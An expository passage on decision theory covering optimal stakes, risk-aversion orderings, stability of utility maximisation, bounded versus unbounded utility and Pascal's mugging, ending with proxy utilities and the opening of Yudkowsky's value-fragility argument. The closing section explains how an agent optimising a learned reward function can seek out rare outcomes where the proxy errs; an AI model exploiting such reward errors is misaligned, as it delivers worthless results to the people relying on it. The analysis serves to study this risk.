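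The leader's budget isn't always large enough for a robust allocation. Wu and colleagues study the best payoff the leader could get if the follower always broke ties in her favour. For a leader who gains from visits to the states where she can place rewards, they prove that some interior allocation achieves this payoff if and only if she could achieve it without using her whole budget. They also show that if some allocation guarantees this payoff however the follower breaks ties, some interior allocation does too.

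An interior allocation doesn't always give the follower a single best route. If two routes pass through the same rewarded states and reach the same goal, they tie under every allocation. This doesn't matter if the leader cares only about visits to the rewarded states. But suppose she wants the follower to pass through a particular state and can place a reward only at the end of his journey. Routes through that state then earn the same as routes that avoid it, so no allocation can guarantee that he passes through it.

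The problem is that she can change too few of the rewards. Wu and colleagues prove that the follower's visit frequencies are unique if the reward function stays in a policy's optimality region after any small enough change to any of the rewards. If another optimal policy had different visit frequencies, a tiny bonus could break the tie in its favour and move the reward function out of the region.

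An agent that is uncertain about its rewards can choose the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case. Sometimes that policy is to randomise. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which. Either action alone could earn 0, but tossing a coin between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that randomising can also be best in decisions over many steps, and that the best worst-case policy may depend on where the agent starts if the uncertain rewards in different states are linked.

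Tan and Hartman warn that choosing the policy with the best worst case can be too cautious. If b could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, Hedge is worth between 0.4 and 0.7, while Risky is always worth 0.5. Risky therefore has the best worst case, but Hedge is the better choice whenever b is above 0.4.

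## Choices of degree and the shape of the utility curve

An agent choosing among Risky, Hedge and Safe either keeps its policy or switches to a quite different one. Someone deciding how much to bet, save or invest can also adjust the amount slightly when her utilities change a little. How far she adjusts depends largely on how quickly her expected utility falls on either side of the best amount.

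### The size of the response

Suppose she chooses an amount x, and her expected utility F(x, t) also depends on a number t that describes her utility function. At the best amount x*, a little more or less makes no difference, so the slope of F in the direction of x is zero. If t rises slightly, x* has to move so that the slope stays at zero. Writing derivatives as subscripts, the rise in t changes the slope by F_xt per unit, and the move in x* changes it by F_xx × dx*/dt. These two effects must cancel, which gives

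dx*/dt = −F_xt / F_xx.

The cross-derivative F_xt measures how much a rise in t adds to the value of another unit of x. The objective's curvature, F_xx, is negative at a rounded peak, so x* rises with t when F_xt is positive. Because F_xx is in the denominator of dx*/dt = −F_xt/F_xx, the response is larger when the peak is flatter.

Suppose again that a person divides 12 hours between two projects, where x hours on either are worth √x. If the first project becomes t times as valuable, she spends x hours on it to maximise t√x + √(12 − x). At t = 1 she spends 6 hours on each project. The cross-derivative is 0.204 and the curvature is −0.034, so x rises at a rate of 6 hours per unit increase in t. If the first project becomes 1% more valuable, she moves about 0.06 hours to it, which is less than four minutes.

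If x hours are instead worth x^0.99, which is almost a straight line, the response is 300. The same 1% now moves about 2.8 hours. The formula gives 3 because it is exact only for very small changes. Relative to the value of an extra hour, the objective is 50 times flatter than before. With an exactly straight line, any advantage would move all 12 hours to the first project.

### How much to stake

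Now consider an even-money bet that the agent wins with probability 0.6. She can stake any share f of her wealth, which becomes 1 + f times as large if she wins and 1 − f times as large if she loses. Her utility function has constant relative risk aversion k:

u(w) = w^(1−k)/(1 − k), or ln w when k = 1.

With these functions, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to w^−k. Doubling her wealth halves that value if k = 1 and quarters it if k = 2. At the best stake, the expected gain from staking slightly more equals the expected loss, so 0.6(1 + f)^−k = 0.4(1 − f)^−k. Solving for f gives

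f = (1.5^(1/k) − 1)/(1.5^(1/k) + 1).

| k | Share staked | Fall in the share if k rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.05 points |
| 1 | 20% | 0.19 points |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.68 points |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.5 points |

A risk-neutral agent (k = 0) stakes everything, because each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average.

The 20% at k = 1 is the Kelly stake. John Kelly showed in 1956 that a gambler who repeats such a bet maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth by maximising its expected logarithm. At this stake her wealth grows by about 2% a bet in the long run. At 38% it grows by only about 0.1%, and at 97% it almost certainly dwindles to nothing, although its expected value still rises by 19% a bet. Agents with k below 1 accept lower long-run growth because they give more weight to the rare long winning runs that raise the expected value.

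A small change in utility can make the best stake on a fair bet jump from nothing to everything. Suppose a bettor with wealth 1 can stake any fraction f of it on an even-money bet that she wins with probability 0.5. Her utility is u(w) = w − c(w − 1)², where c is a small number that sets how much the curve bends, so staking f has expected utility 1 − cf². If c is positive, however small, the curve bends downward and she stakes nothing. If c is negative, it bends upward and she stakes everything. At c = 0 all stakes are equally good. Moving c from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the utility of any wealth between 0 and 2 by at most 0.002, but it is enough to make her stake everything. Measured by her original utility function, that lowers her expected utility by only 0.001.

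The response formula does not predict this jump. While c is positive, the best stake is zero and the cross-derivative at that stake is also zero, so the formula predicts zero response until the curvature vanishes.

With a slight edge, her best stake changes steeply with c instead of jumping. If she wins with probability 0.505, the best stake is 0.005/c, up to a limit of 1. She stakes 5% when c is 0.1, 50% when c is 0.01, and everything when c is 0.005 or less.

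### Merton's share

Robert Merton solved a version of this problem for investors in 1969. An investor with constant relative risk aversion divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one, and can rebalance continuously. If the risky asset's price moves randomly without sudden jumps, and its average return and variance don't change, she should always hold this share of her wealth in it:

share = excess return / (k × variance).

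The excess return m is the risky asset's average return minus the safe return. To derive the formula, suppose she holds a share s in the risky asset, whose return has variance v. This is worth as much to her as a certain extra return of sm − ½ks²v a year, which is highest when s = m/(kv).

With an excess return of 5% and a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), she holds 125% if k = 1, borrowing the equivalent of a quarter of her wealth, 62.5% if k = 2, 25% if k = 5 and 12.5% if k = 10. For the 60% bet, which has an excess return of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96, the formula gives 20.8% instead of the correct 20% if k = 1, but 208% instead of 97% if k = 0.1. The second error is large because the formula assumes that she can cut her holding as losses mount, which a bettor can't do halfway through a bet.

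The objective can be very flat when two investments are close substitutes. Suppose an investor with k = 2 splits her money equally between two funds with the same average return and variance. The difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 5%. She then approves of the first fund slightly more, as if it paid an extra 0.1% a year. Her share in it rises by 0.001/(2 × 0.0025) = 0.2, from 50% to 70%. If the standard deviation of the difference were 2%, she would move everything into the first fund.

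### When more risk-averse means less risk

The number k describes only one family of utility functions. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proposed absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), as a measure for any smooth utility curve. It is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. Multiplying it by w gives relative risk aversion, which equals k for the family above.

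*Alternative Approaches to Comparative nth-Degree Risk Aversion* (2020) recounts Pratt's 1964 proof that this measure corresponds to behaviour. One person's measure is higher than another's at every level of wealth exactly when her risk premium is larger, and exactly when her probability premium is larger. The risk premium is the sum she would pay to avoid a fair gamble, and the probability premium is the extra chance of winning she would need to accept it. Someone with $100 and k = 1 would pay $2.02 to avoid winning or losing $20 on a fair coin toss, and would accept the gamble if her chance of winning were at least 55%. With k = 2, she would pay $4 and need a chance of at least 60%.

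Arrow and Pratt also showed that the more risk-averse of two investors holds no more of a risky asset when the alternative is safe. Suppose the less risk-averse investor has chosen her best holding, so the benefit of holding slightly more of the asset in good years exactly balances the harm in bad years. With the same holding, the more risk-averse investor gives relatively less weight to extra money in good years, when she is richer, and relatively more in bad years. For her the harm outweighs the benefit, so she does better by holding less.

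The argument works only if the investor is richer in the years when the risky asset does better than the alternative. If the alternative is also risky, this may not hold. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt measures are generally too weak to compare risky situations. The following invented example shows how the usual result can fail. It gives an investor's final wealth if she puts everything into one of two funds.

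| | Bad year (probability 1/2) | Good year, heads (1/4) | Good year, tails (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fund | $20 | $100 | $100 |
| Coin fund | $22 | $152 | $52 |

On average, the coin fund pays $2 more than the plain fund in both good and bad years, but in good years it adds a coin toss for $50. An investor with k = 1 puts 45% of her money into the coin fund, one with k = 2 puts in 73%, and one with k = 3 puts in all of it. The extra $2 in a bad year comes when she is poorest, while she faces the coin toss only when she is fairly rich, so the more risk-averse she is, the more the $2 matters to her compared with the gamble.

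Ross proposed a stricter ordering. A person with utility function u is strongly more risk-averse than one with v if some number λ satisfies

u″(x)/v″(x) ≥ λ ≥ u′(y)/v′(y), for all levels of wealth x and y.

Ross's ordering compares the curvature at one level of wealth with the value of an extra dollar at every other level. An investor with k = 2 is strongly more risk-averse than one with k = 1 only if the highest possible wealth is at most twice the lowest. In the example, the highest is more than seven times the lowest, so the ordering doesn't rank the two investors.

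The ordinary measure works better if the two risks are independent. Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981), in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, extend the result on risk premiums to an investor who has to keep one risk and can pay to remove another, independent one. This holds if at least one of the two people being compared doesn't become more risk-averse as she gets richer. The coin toss isn't independent of the plain fund's return, because it happens only in good years.

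Even Ross's ordering depends on what counts as a riskier asset. His definition is based on the difference between the two assets' returns, given the return on the less risky one. *Ross' Measure of Risk Aversion and Portfolio Selection* (Hadar and Seo, 1990) shows that under a more common definition, such as the same average return with a wider spread, a strongly more risk-averse investor may still hold more of the riskier asset.

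### Predictions that hold for every risk-averse investor

An analyst might hope to predict how someone will respond to a change in payoffs without knowing her utility function. Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, asks which changes lead any risk-averse person, whatever her utility function and beliefs, to make a less risky choice or keep the same one.

If all the gains on a risky asset increase by one factor and all the losses by a larger one, no risk-averse investor will hold more of it. For example, gains might grow by 10% and losses by 20%.

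A simple fall in all returns doesn't meet Whitmeyer's conditions, and it can lead a person whose utility curve never bends upward to take more risk. Suppose such a person wants $1,000 more than she has and cares very little about money beyond that. An asset either gains or loses 10%, and she thinks it will probably gain, so she invests $10,000. If the returns fall to a gain of 8% or a loss of 12%, she must invest $12,500 to reach her target, and she will if she is confident enough of a gain.

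Whitmeyer finds a similar result for insurance. When the price and the possible loss both fall, some people can buy less insurance, however large the price cut. To be sure that demand won't fall, we need to know that the price hasn't risen and the possible loss hasn't shrunk.

### When nearly the same utility means nearly the same investments

Berge's theorem guarantees that the bettor's stake changes gradually in most cases, because strict concavity gives her a single best stake. The fair bet is an exception, because all stakes are equally good at c = 0.

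An investor who trades over many years chooses among infinitely many patterns of future wealth with no upper limit, so her choices may not form the compact set that Berge's theorem requires. Jouini and Napp (2004), in *Convergence of utility functions and convergence of optimal strategies*, assumed a complete market, in which an investor can trade her way to any pattern of payoffs she can afford. They proved that if a sequence of utility functions converges to a limit at every level of wealth, and the functions satisfy a bound on their growth, then the optimal wealth and consumption at each date converge as well. An investor with an imperfect estimate of her own utility function can therefore find a nearly optimal strategy.

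*Continuity of Utility-Maximization with Respect to Preferences* (Larsen, 2009) gives a condition under which the optimal result depends continuously on the utility function in incomplete markets, where investors can't trade away every risk. It also gives an example of a simple complete market in which continuity fails without such a condition.

Kardaras and Žitković (2011), in *Stability of the Utility Maximization Problem with Random Endowment in Incomplete Markets*, let utilities and beliefs vary together, and allow the investor to own assets she can't sell. They assume that the utility functions are strictly concave and converge at every level of wealth, and that the probabilities converge in total variation. They also assume uniform integrability, which stops very unlikely events from having a lasting influence on the calculation. The investor's optimal final wealth then converges in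 probability, meaning that the chance of it differing from its limit by more than any given amount shrinks to zero.

Concavity matters because the best investment depends on the slope of the utility curve, and two curves can be close together but have very different slopes. Adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000w) changes the utility of any wealth w by at most 0.001, but changes the slope by up to 1. A curve with such steep ripples usually isn't concave. As Kardaras and Žitković note, if concave utility functions converge at every level of wealth, their slopes converge too.

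The integrability condition is needed because utilities can converge at each level of wealth while still differing greatly at higher and higher levels. This matters when utility is unbounded; if all the utility functions share an upper bound, the condition holds automatically. Without the condition, the optimal wealth may not converge even if the utility function is fixed and only the beliefs change. Kardaras and Žitković describe such an example, in which the beliefs converge in total variation.

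For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, *The Stability of the Constrained Utility Maximization Problem* (Mocha and Westray, 2011) proves that the whole investment strategy depends continuously on k, even under constraints such as a ban on short selling. The proof assumes that the market's reward for taking risk does not become extreme too often. For exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion, Xing (2012) notes in *Stability of the Exponential Utility Maximization Problem with Respect to Preferences* that if the risk aversion of an investor with no other risky wealth doubles, all the gains and losses from her best strategy halve.

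Most of these theorems don't establish how close two utility functions must be for the investments to be within, say, 1% of each other. Kardaras and Žitković call their own results qualitative and leave the size of the response to future work.

### Why a sizeable error may cost little

Let V(t) be the highest expected utility available when the parameter is t. A change in t affects V directly and also by moving the best choice, so

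dV/dt = F_t + F_x × dx*/dt.

At a smooth peak F_x is zero, so the second term vanishes. This is the envelope theorem. For a very small change in t, the agent does as well keeping her old choice as finding the new best one.

Choosing an amount that is wrong by d lowers expected utility by about ½ × |F_xx| × d², so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. In the 60% bet with k = 1, the curvature F_xx is −1.04, so staking 25% instead of 20% lowers expected utility by about ½ × 1.04 × 0.05² = 0.0013. That is as bad for her as losing 0.13% of her wealth.

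We can apply this to a bettor whose k is really 1 but who acts as if it were something else:

| Acts as if k were | Stake | Equivalent loss of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 62% |

Halving the stake reduces expected utility only slightly, but staking 97% is disastrous. The quadratic approximation works only near the peak, so it does not apply to an error that large. It also fails when the best choice is at the edge of what is possible. A risk-neutral bettor, for example, should stake everything, and her expected wealth falls by 0.2 cents for every cent she holds back, so her loss is proportional to her error even when the error is small.

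Misjudging one's utility can do more harm when the peak is flatter. For the same cross-derivative, halving the curvature doubles the error in the choice. The loss is half the curvature times the square of the error, so it doubles too. If the person with two projects overestimates the value of the first by 1%, she loses little because the misjudgement is small: 0.001% of her total when hours are worth √x, and 0.11% when they are worth x^0.99.

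Economists call behaviour near-rational if it isn't optimal but the agent loses very little by it. Akerlof and Yellen (1985), in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle*, show that such behaviour can still have large effects on an economy. In their model, some agents are slow to change prices and wages after a change in the money supply. These agents' loss is proportional to the square of the shock, but the effect on real economic activity is proportional to the shock itself. A 1% shock therefore causes them a loss on the order of 0.01% and changes real activity by something on the order of 1%. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of competitive markets in which some firms expand hiring and production whenever demand rises.

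Near-rational behaviour also makes it hard to test theories of choice. According to the permanent income theory, people should base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, so a temporary rise in income should have little effect on their spending. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated what a consumer loses by spending all her income each period instead. In the settings that economists had used to test the theory on national data, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter. Cochrane writes that waiting to spend until a cheque arrives, instead of starting when the consumer learns of it, can cost "a few cents".

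These figures come from national data, in which the ups and downs of individual incomes largely cancel out. Someone whose spending is ten times as far from the best plan loses about a hundred times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the deviation.

Cochrane concluded that the theory's predictions for these tests aren't robust to small costs, such as the trouble of gathering information. He proposed treating all behaviour with a trivial cost as consistent with a theory, just as statisticians allow for sampling error. The same allowance limits what we can infer about a utility function from a choice of degree. In the 60% bet, a bettor with k = 1 loses at most about 0.13% of her wealth by staking anything from 15% to 25% of it. An observer who assumed that she never makes mistakes would infer a k of 1.34 from a 15% stake and 0.79 from a 25% stake.

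## Rare and extreme outcomes

The regret bound of 2e holds only if two utility functions differ by at most e at every outcome, so it doesn't cover functions that agree closely on ordinary outcomes but not on extreme ones. A very unlikely outcome can determine the choice if its utility is large enough, and some utility functions have no upper limit.

### A component with a weight of one millionth

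Suppose an agent has a bounded utility function v, and we add a second, unbounded function w with a weight of one millionth:

u(o) = v(o) + 0.000001 × w(o).

If w is between 0 and 1 at every ordinary outcome, u and v differ there by at most a millionth. Now we offer the agent a sure good with v = 1, or a 1 in 10^k chance of a prize with w = 10^(2k). To keep the sums simple, let the prize have v = 0, the sure good have w = 0, and losing the gamble be worth 0 on both. The gamble's expected utility is then

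10^(−k) × 10^(−6) × 10^(2k) = 10^(k−6).

| k | Chance of the prize | w at the prize | Gamble's expected utility | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^10 | 0.1 | Sure good |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 10^12 | 1 | Tie |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 10^14 | 10 | Gamble |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10^20 | 10,000 | Gamble |

Once k reaches 7, the agent gives up the sure good for a gamble that it will almost certainly lose. The gamble is worth nothing under v, so the regret is 1, which is a million times the largest difference between u and v at any ordinary outcome.

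A smaller weight only moves the switch to a higher k. With a weight of one trillionth, the agent takes the gamble once k reaches 13. The agent still switches because w grows faster than the probability shrinks. If w were 10^k instead, the gamble would be worth one millionth at any odds.

A bound on w prevents this. If w is always between 0 and M, then u exceeds v by at most M/1,000,000 at any outcome, so the agent loses at most that much as measured by v. With M = 1,000, the loss is at most 0.001. Even M = 10^12 is low enough to stop the agent from preferring the gamble in the table. The two options still tie at k = 6, but after that w stays at its maximum while the chance of winning keeps falling, so at k = 7 the gamble is worth only 0.1. With M = 10^14, the agent would take the gamble at k = 7, be indifferent at k = 8 and refuse it at longer odds.

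### Small errors in beliefs

When utility is unbounded, a small error in the agent's probabilities can also greatly reduce its expected utility. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) studied errors in utilities and beliefs together. They use a loss function, which is a utility function with its sign reversed. The agent's loss V(θ, D) depends on its decision D and on an unknown state θ with probability distribution H.

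Now suppose the agent has only approximations to the truth. At stage n, it uses the loss function Wₙ and the beliefs Gₙ, while the true loss function is Lₙ and the true probabilities are Fₙ. As n grows, both loss functions converge uniformly to V, and both distributions converge to H. (Two distributions count as close here if we can turn one into the other by moving a little probability any distance and the rest a short distance.) The agent picks a decision Dₙ(ε) whose expected loss, by its own approximations, is within ε of the lowest possible. The pair (V, H) is strongly stable if, for all such sequences and decisions,

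lim (ε → 0) lim sup (n → ∞) [true expected loss of Dₙ(ε) − lowest possible true expected loss] = 0.

In a strongly stable problem, an agent with nearly correct utilities and beliefs does nearly as well as it would with the correct ones.

In a 1976 version of the paper, Kadane and Chuang prove that we can ignore errors in the loss function and check only what happens when beliefs vary and the loss function stays fixed at V. The reason is much the same as for the uniform regret bound. If Wₙ is within ε of V everywhere, a decision within ε of the best under Wₙ is within 3ε of the best under V. A uniformly small change of utility therefore can't make a problem unstable.

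A small change in beliefs can change the optimal decision substantially when rare outcomes are extreme enough. Suppose an agent estimates an unknown number θ and its loss is the square of its error. Its best estimate is the mean of θ, which we take to be 0. If we move 1/n of the probability to θ = n, the mean rises to 1, however large n is. An agent that still answers 0 then has an expected loss 1 higher than necessary, even when n is so large that the old and new probabilities are almost the same. Squared error is therefore unstable on the real line, whatever the original beliefs.

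*Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) gives a more extreme version, with the small probability placed on θ = n² instead of θ = n. If n = 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance that θ is a million raises the best estimate from 0 to 1,000. Answering 0 instead of 1,000 then increases the expected loss by a million.

Absolute error, like squared error, is unbounded on the real line, but Kadane and Chuang show that it is strongly stable whenever some estimate has a finite expected loss. For any θ, the absolute errors of the estimates 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so a tiny chance of an extreme θ hardly affects the comparison between them. Their squared errors differ by 2θ − 1, which is unbounded.

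Slow growth in the loss isn't always enough, because the agent may be able to make very extreme decisions. Suppose the loss from an underestimate is the full size of the error, while the loss from an overestimate is at most 1. If θ is almost certainly 0 but has a 1/n chance of being 2n, estimating 0 gives an expected loss of 2, while estimating 2n gives an expected loss of less than 1.

A bounded loss function is strongly stable with any beliefs if it is continuous in θ uniformly in D, meaning that a small enough change in θ has little effect on the loss from any decision. If all losses are between −B and B, moving 1/n of the probability changes each decision's expected loss by at most 2B/n. The rest of the probability may move a short distance, but this has little effect on expected loss because of the continuity condition. For example, squared error meets both conditions if θ and the estimates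 are restricted to between 0 and 100.

Even a bounded loss can be unstable if it is discontinuous. Suppose an inspector must stop lorries that weigh more than 10 tonnes, and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. If a lorry weighs a gram over the limit and she believes it weighs a gram under, she lets it through and loses 1. She would lose just as much if her error were a thousand times smaller.

Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, describe Salinetti's test for a weaker kind of stability, in which the agent chooses using H and only the true probabilities vary. The test applies when the agent's data make extreme states improbable enough to keep the loss times the likelihood bounded. Under a mild continuity condition, the problem is stable if and only if some near-optimal decisions stay within a bounded range as the probabilities converge to H. In Stanca's example,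 by contrast, the best estimates grow without limit.

### St Petersburg and Pascal's mugging

Besides stability, another reason to want a bounded utility function is that unbounded utility can lead to choices that most people find absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls a theory reckless if it ranks any sure payoff, however good, below an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite payoff. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when the utility of payoffs has no upper bound.

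In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. A gambler with logarithmic utility, like the one who bets the Kelly stake, would value the game at $4 if she had no other money. But logarithmic utility is unbounded, so we can make her expected utility infinite by choosing larger prizes whose utilities are 2, 4, 8, and so on. Karl Menger had made this point about unbounded utility functions by 1934.

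If she plays this game and wins, she would exchange her prize, whatever it is, for another game, although the new game is no better than the one she just played. She also prefers any chance of playing, however small, to any certain finite payoff. This violates the continuity axiom, because no mixture of the game and nothing is exactly as good to her as a modest sure payoff. If her utility function is bounded, the game has a finite expected utility and neither problem arises.

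Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory with a transitive ranking, even one that rejects expected utility theory, must give up one of two appealing principles. One is that a gamble is at least as good as another if, whatever happens, its outcome is at least as good. The other is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible outcome of that gamble.

Pascal's mugging, a case Nick Bostrom published in 2009, requires only a finite prize. An unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. The man thinks this is almost impossible, so the mugger raises the offer. If the wallet is worth 1 and the man gives the promise a probability p, he should hand over the wallet once the reward is worth more than 1/p. He can still refuse if p falls in proportion as the promised reward grows, but an unbounded utility function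 doesn't ensure that it will. If no reward can be worth more than M, he can refuse every offer that he gives a probability below 1/M.

Infinite payoffs make matters worse. A reckless agent who thinks an infinite payoff is better than any finite one will prefer any chance of it to any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. These descendants can build an excellent finite utopia or look for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and continue however often it fails.

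### The costs of a bound

Beckstead and Thomas also find serious problems with the alternative, which they call timidity. A timid theory implies that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this means that the utility of payoffs is bounded above.

In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems clearly worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. If utility is proportional to the number of years, the person should accept every exchange. If the utility of Y years is instead Y/(Y + 100), which never reaches 1, the person should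 refuse the sixth exchange, keeping 100,000 years with probability 0.995 rather than taking a million years with probability 0.994.

A bound on utility can also make an agent give too much weight to small losses, though it may seem reasonable to protect a payoff that is already enormous. Suppose a project has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version has a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.001 chance of saving 999, which looks much better. Each further version multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller, and also looks much better than the one before. After 1,000 steps in total, the project has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent that prefers the original project to this last version must reject at least one of the steps.

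The choice can also depend on things the agent can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that a large number of people may come to exist in a distant galaxy, and that nothing we do affects whether they will. One option would create an equally large number here, but only with a tiny probability and only if the distant people don't exist. A second option would create a trillion times as many, with a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant people do exist. If the distant people would bring the world close enough to the upper bound on utility, the first option is better.

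A bound on utility doesn't rule out all long shots either. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was also excellent, but they can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may be better than one that helps everyone if it is false. If the past was excellent, the world is already so close to the bound that helping everyone adds almost nothing.

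Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his central case, $2,000 can either prevent a death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He accepts that choosing the research seems wrong, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

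One of Wilkinson's arguments is that multiplying all the values at stake by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. A bounded utility function violates this. If the utility of saving x lives is 1 − e^(−x/1000), a half chance of saving 300 is better than saving 100 for certain, but saving 2,000 for certain is better than a half chance of saving 6,000. Wilkinson finds this implausible because each life adds the same moral value. A defender of bounded utility can reply that the function also expresses an attitude to risk, and that it is consistent to be more cautious when more lives are at stake. Wilkinson applies the argument only to moral value, and agrees that a person may reasonably care less about each extra dollar or apple.

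He also argues that the choice between two charities shouldn't depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, since neither charity can change it. Adding the same value to every outcome should therefore not change the ranking of options. If total value can be any number, positive or negative, no utility function with both an upper and a lower bound meets this condition. A function with only an upper bound can meet it. If u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s) and s > 0, adding b to every outcome multiplies all differences in expected utility by e^(−b/s), so the ranking stays the same. But this function has no lower bound, so a mugger could succeed with threats instead of promises.

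Wilkinson has a further objection for people who accept this condition but reject fanaticism. Suppose someone wouldn't prefer a particular long shot to a safe option if she knew the value of the past, whatever that value was. If she is uncertain enough about it, the long shot can give her at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. It then seems that she must prefer the long shot, although she knows that learning the value of the past would change her mind. This can't happen to an agent that maximises a utility function bounded on both sides. Its expected utility is an average over the possible pasts, so if it prefers the long shot now, it would still prefer it after learning which past was real, for at least one of those pasts. The only part of the objection that applies to this agent is the complaint that the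 past shouldn't affect its choices.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to keep utility unbounded but ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. This changes the decision rule instead of the utility function. The simplest version fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Ten years of happy life might have a probability of 1/2, but every detailed way of spending those years has a tiny probability, so following the rule could mean ignoring them all.

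Beckstead and Thomas consider an improved version, which ignores the extreme ends of the range of payoffs except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description but creates a jump at the probability threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. An arbitrarily small error in a probability can therefore lead to the loss of almost everything at stake. The rule also permits long shots with probabilities just above the threshold, which seem no more sensible than those just below it.

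### Uncertainty about the right theory

Even someone who thinks that utility should be bounded may find it hard to keep an unbounded component out of her utility function. Suppose she is unsure which of several theories of value is right, and that she and each theory rank simple gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that she likes one option at least as much as another whenever every theory she takes seriously ranks it at least as high, and strictly prefers it if at least one of them ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights.

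Beckstead and Thomas point out that if even one of these functions is unbounded, the sum is too, except in unusual cases where another theory cancels it out. She must therefore be reckless, even if she thinks all the reckless theories are very unlikely to be true. She could avoid this by following only the theory she considers most probable. But if that theory ranked two options equally, she would have to be indifferent between them, even if every other theory ranked one higher.

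## Utility functions that are nearly right

A proxy utility is a utility function used in place of the true one, usually because nobody knows the true one exactly or can write it down. A proxy can be accurate for almost every outcome, or include almost everything that matters, and still lead an agent to a terrible choice.

### Small errors on average

Suppose an agent has a million options, with true utilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The proxy utility is exact for every option except one, which is worthless but has a proxy utility of 1, higher than all the others. The average error is only one millionth, yet the agent picks the worthless option and gets 0 when it could have had almost 1. This loss is consistent with the uniform regret bound, which depends on the largest error at any single option, and here that error is 1.

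Someone who tests 1,000 options at random will miss the error 99.9% of the time. An agent that chose at random would almost certainly avoid the worthless option too. The maximiser chooses that option because the error gives it the highest rating.

We can vary how hard the agent searches. Suppose it looks at n randomly chosen options and takes the one with the highest proxy utility. It misses the worthless option with probability 1 − n/1,000,000, and the best of n ordinary options is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

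| Options examined | Chance of finding the worthless one | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

Searching more options helps at first, because the best of a larger sample is better. Beyond about 1,000 options, the growing risk of finding the error outweighs this gain.

A small average error does limit the regret if the agent can't give high probability to outcomes that had little weight in the average. Let δ be the average of |u(o) − v(o)| when outcomes have probabilities q(o), and suppose that no available policy makes any outcome more than K times as likely as q does. Each policy's expected utility under v is then within Kδ of its expected utility under u, so the regret is at most 2Kδ, by the same argument as for uniform errors. In the example, q gives each option a probability of one millionth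 and the agent can choose any option for certain, so K is a million. The bound is then 2, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret below 0.01, the average error would have to be below five billionths.

This is a problem for reward functions learned from examples. Training keeps the average error low on the examples, but an agent that optimises the learned function may seek out outcomes that were very rare among them. The agent can therefore have high regret despite low training error, unless that error is low enough to make up for the difference between what the examples covered and what the agent does.

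### The argument that value is fragile

A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves something out. The best-known argument that this could be disastrous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that a future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human values. We can set out the argument as three premises:

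- Human value has several components, and losing any one of certain components would make the future almost worthless.
- An agent that lacks one of these components won't acquire it by itself.
- Valuable things come about because agents that value them work to produce them.

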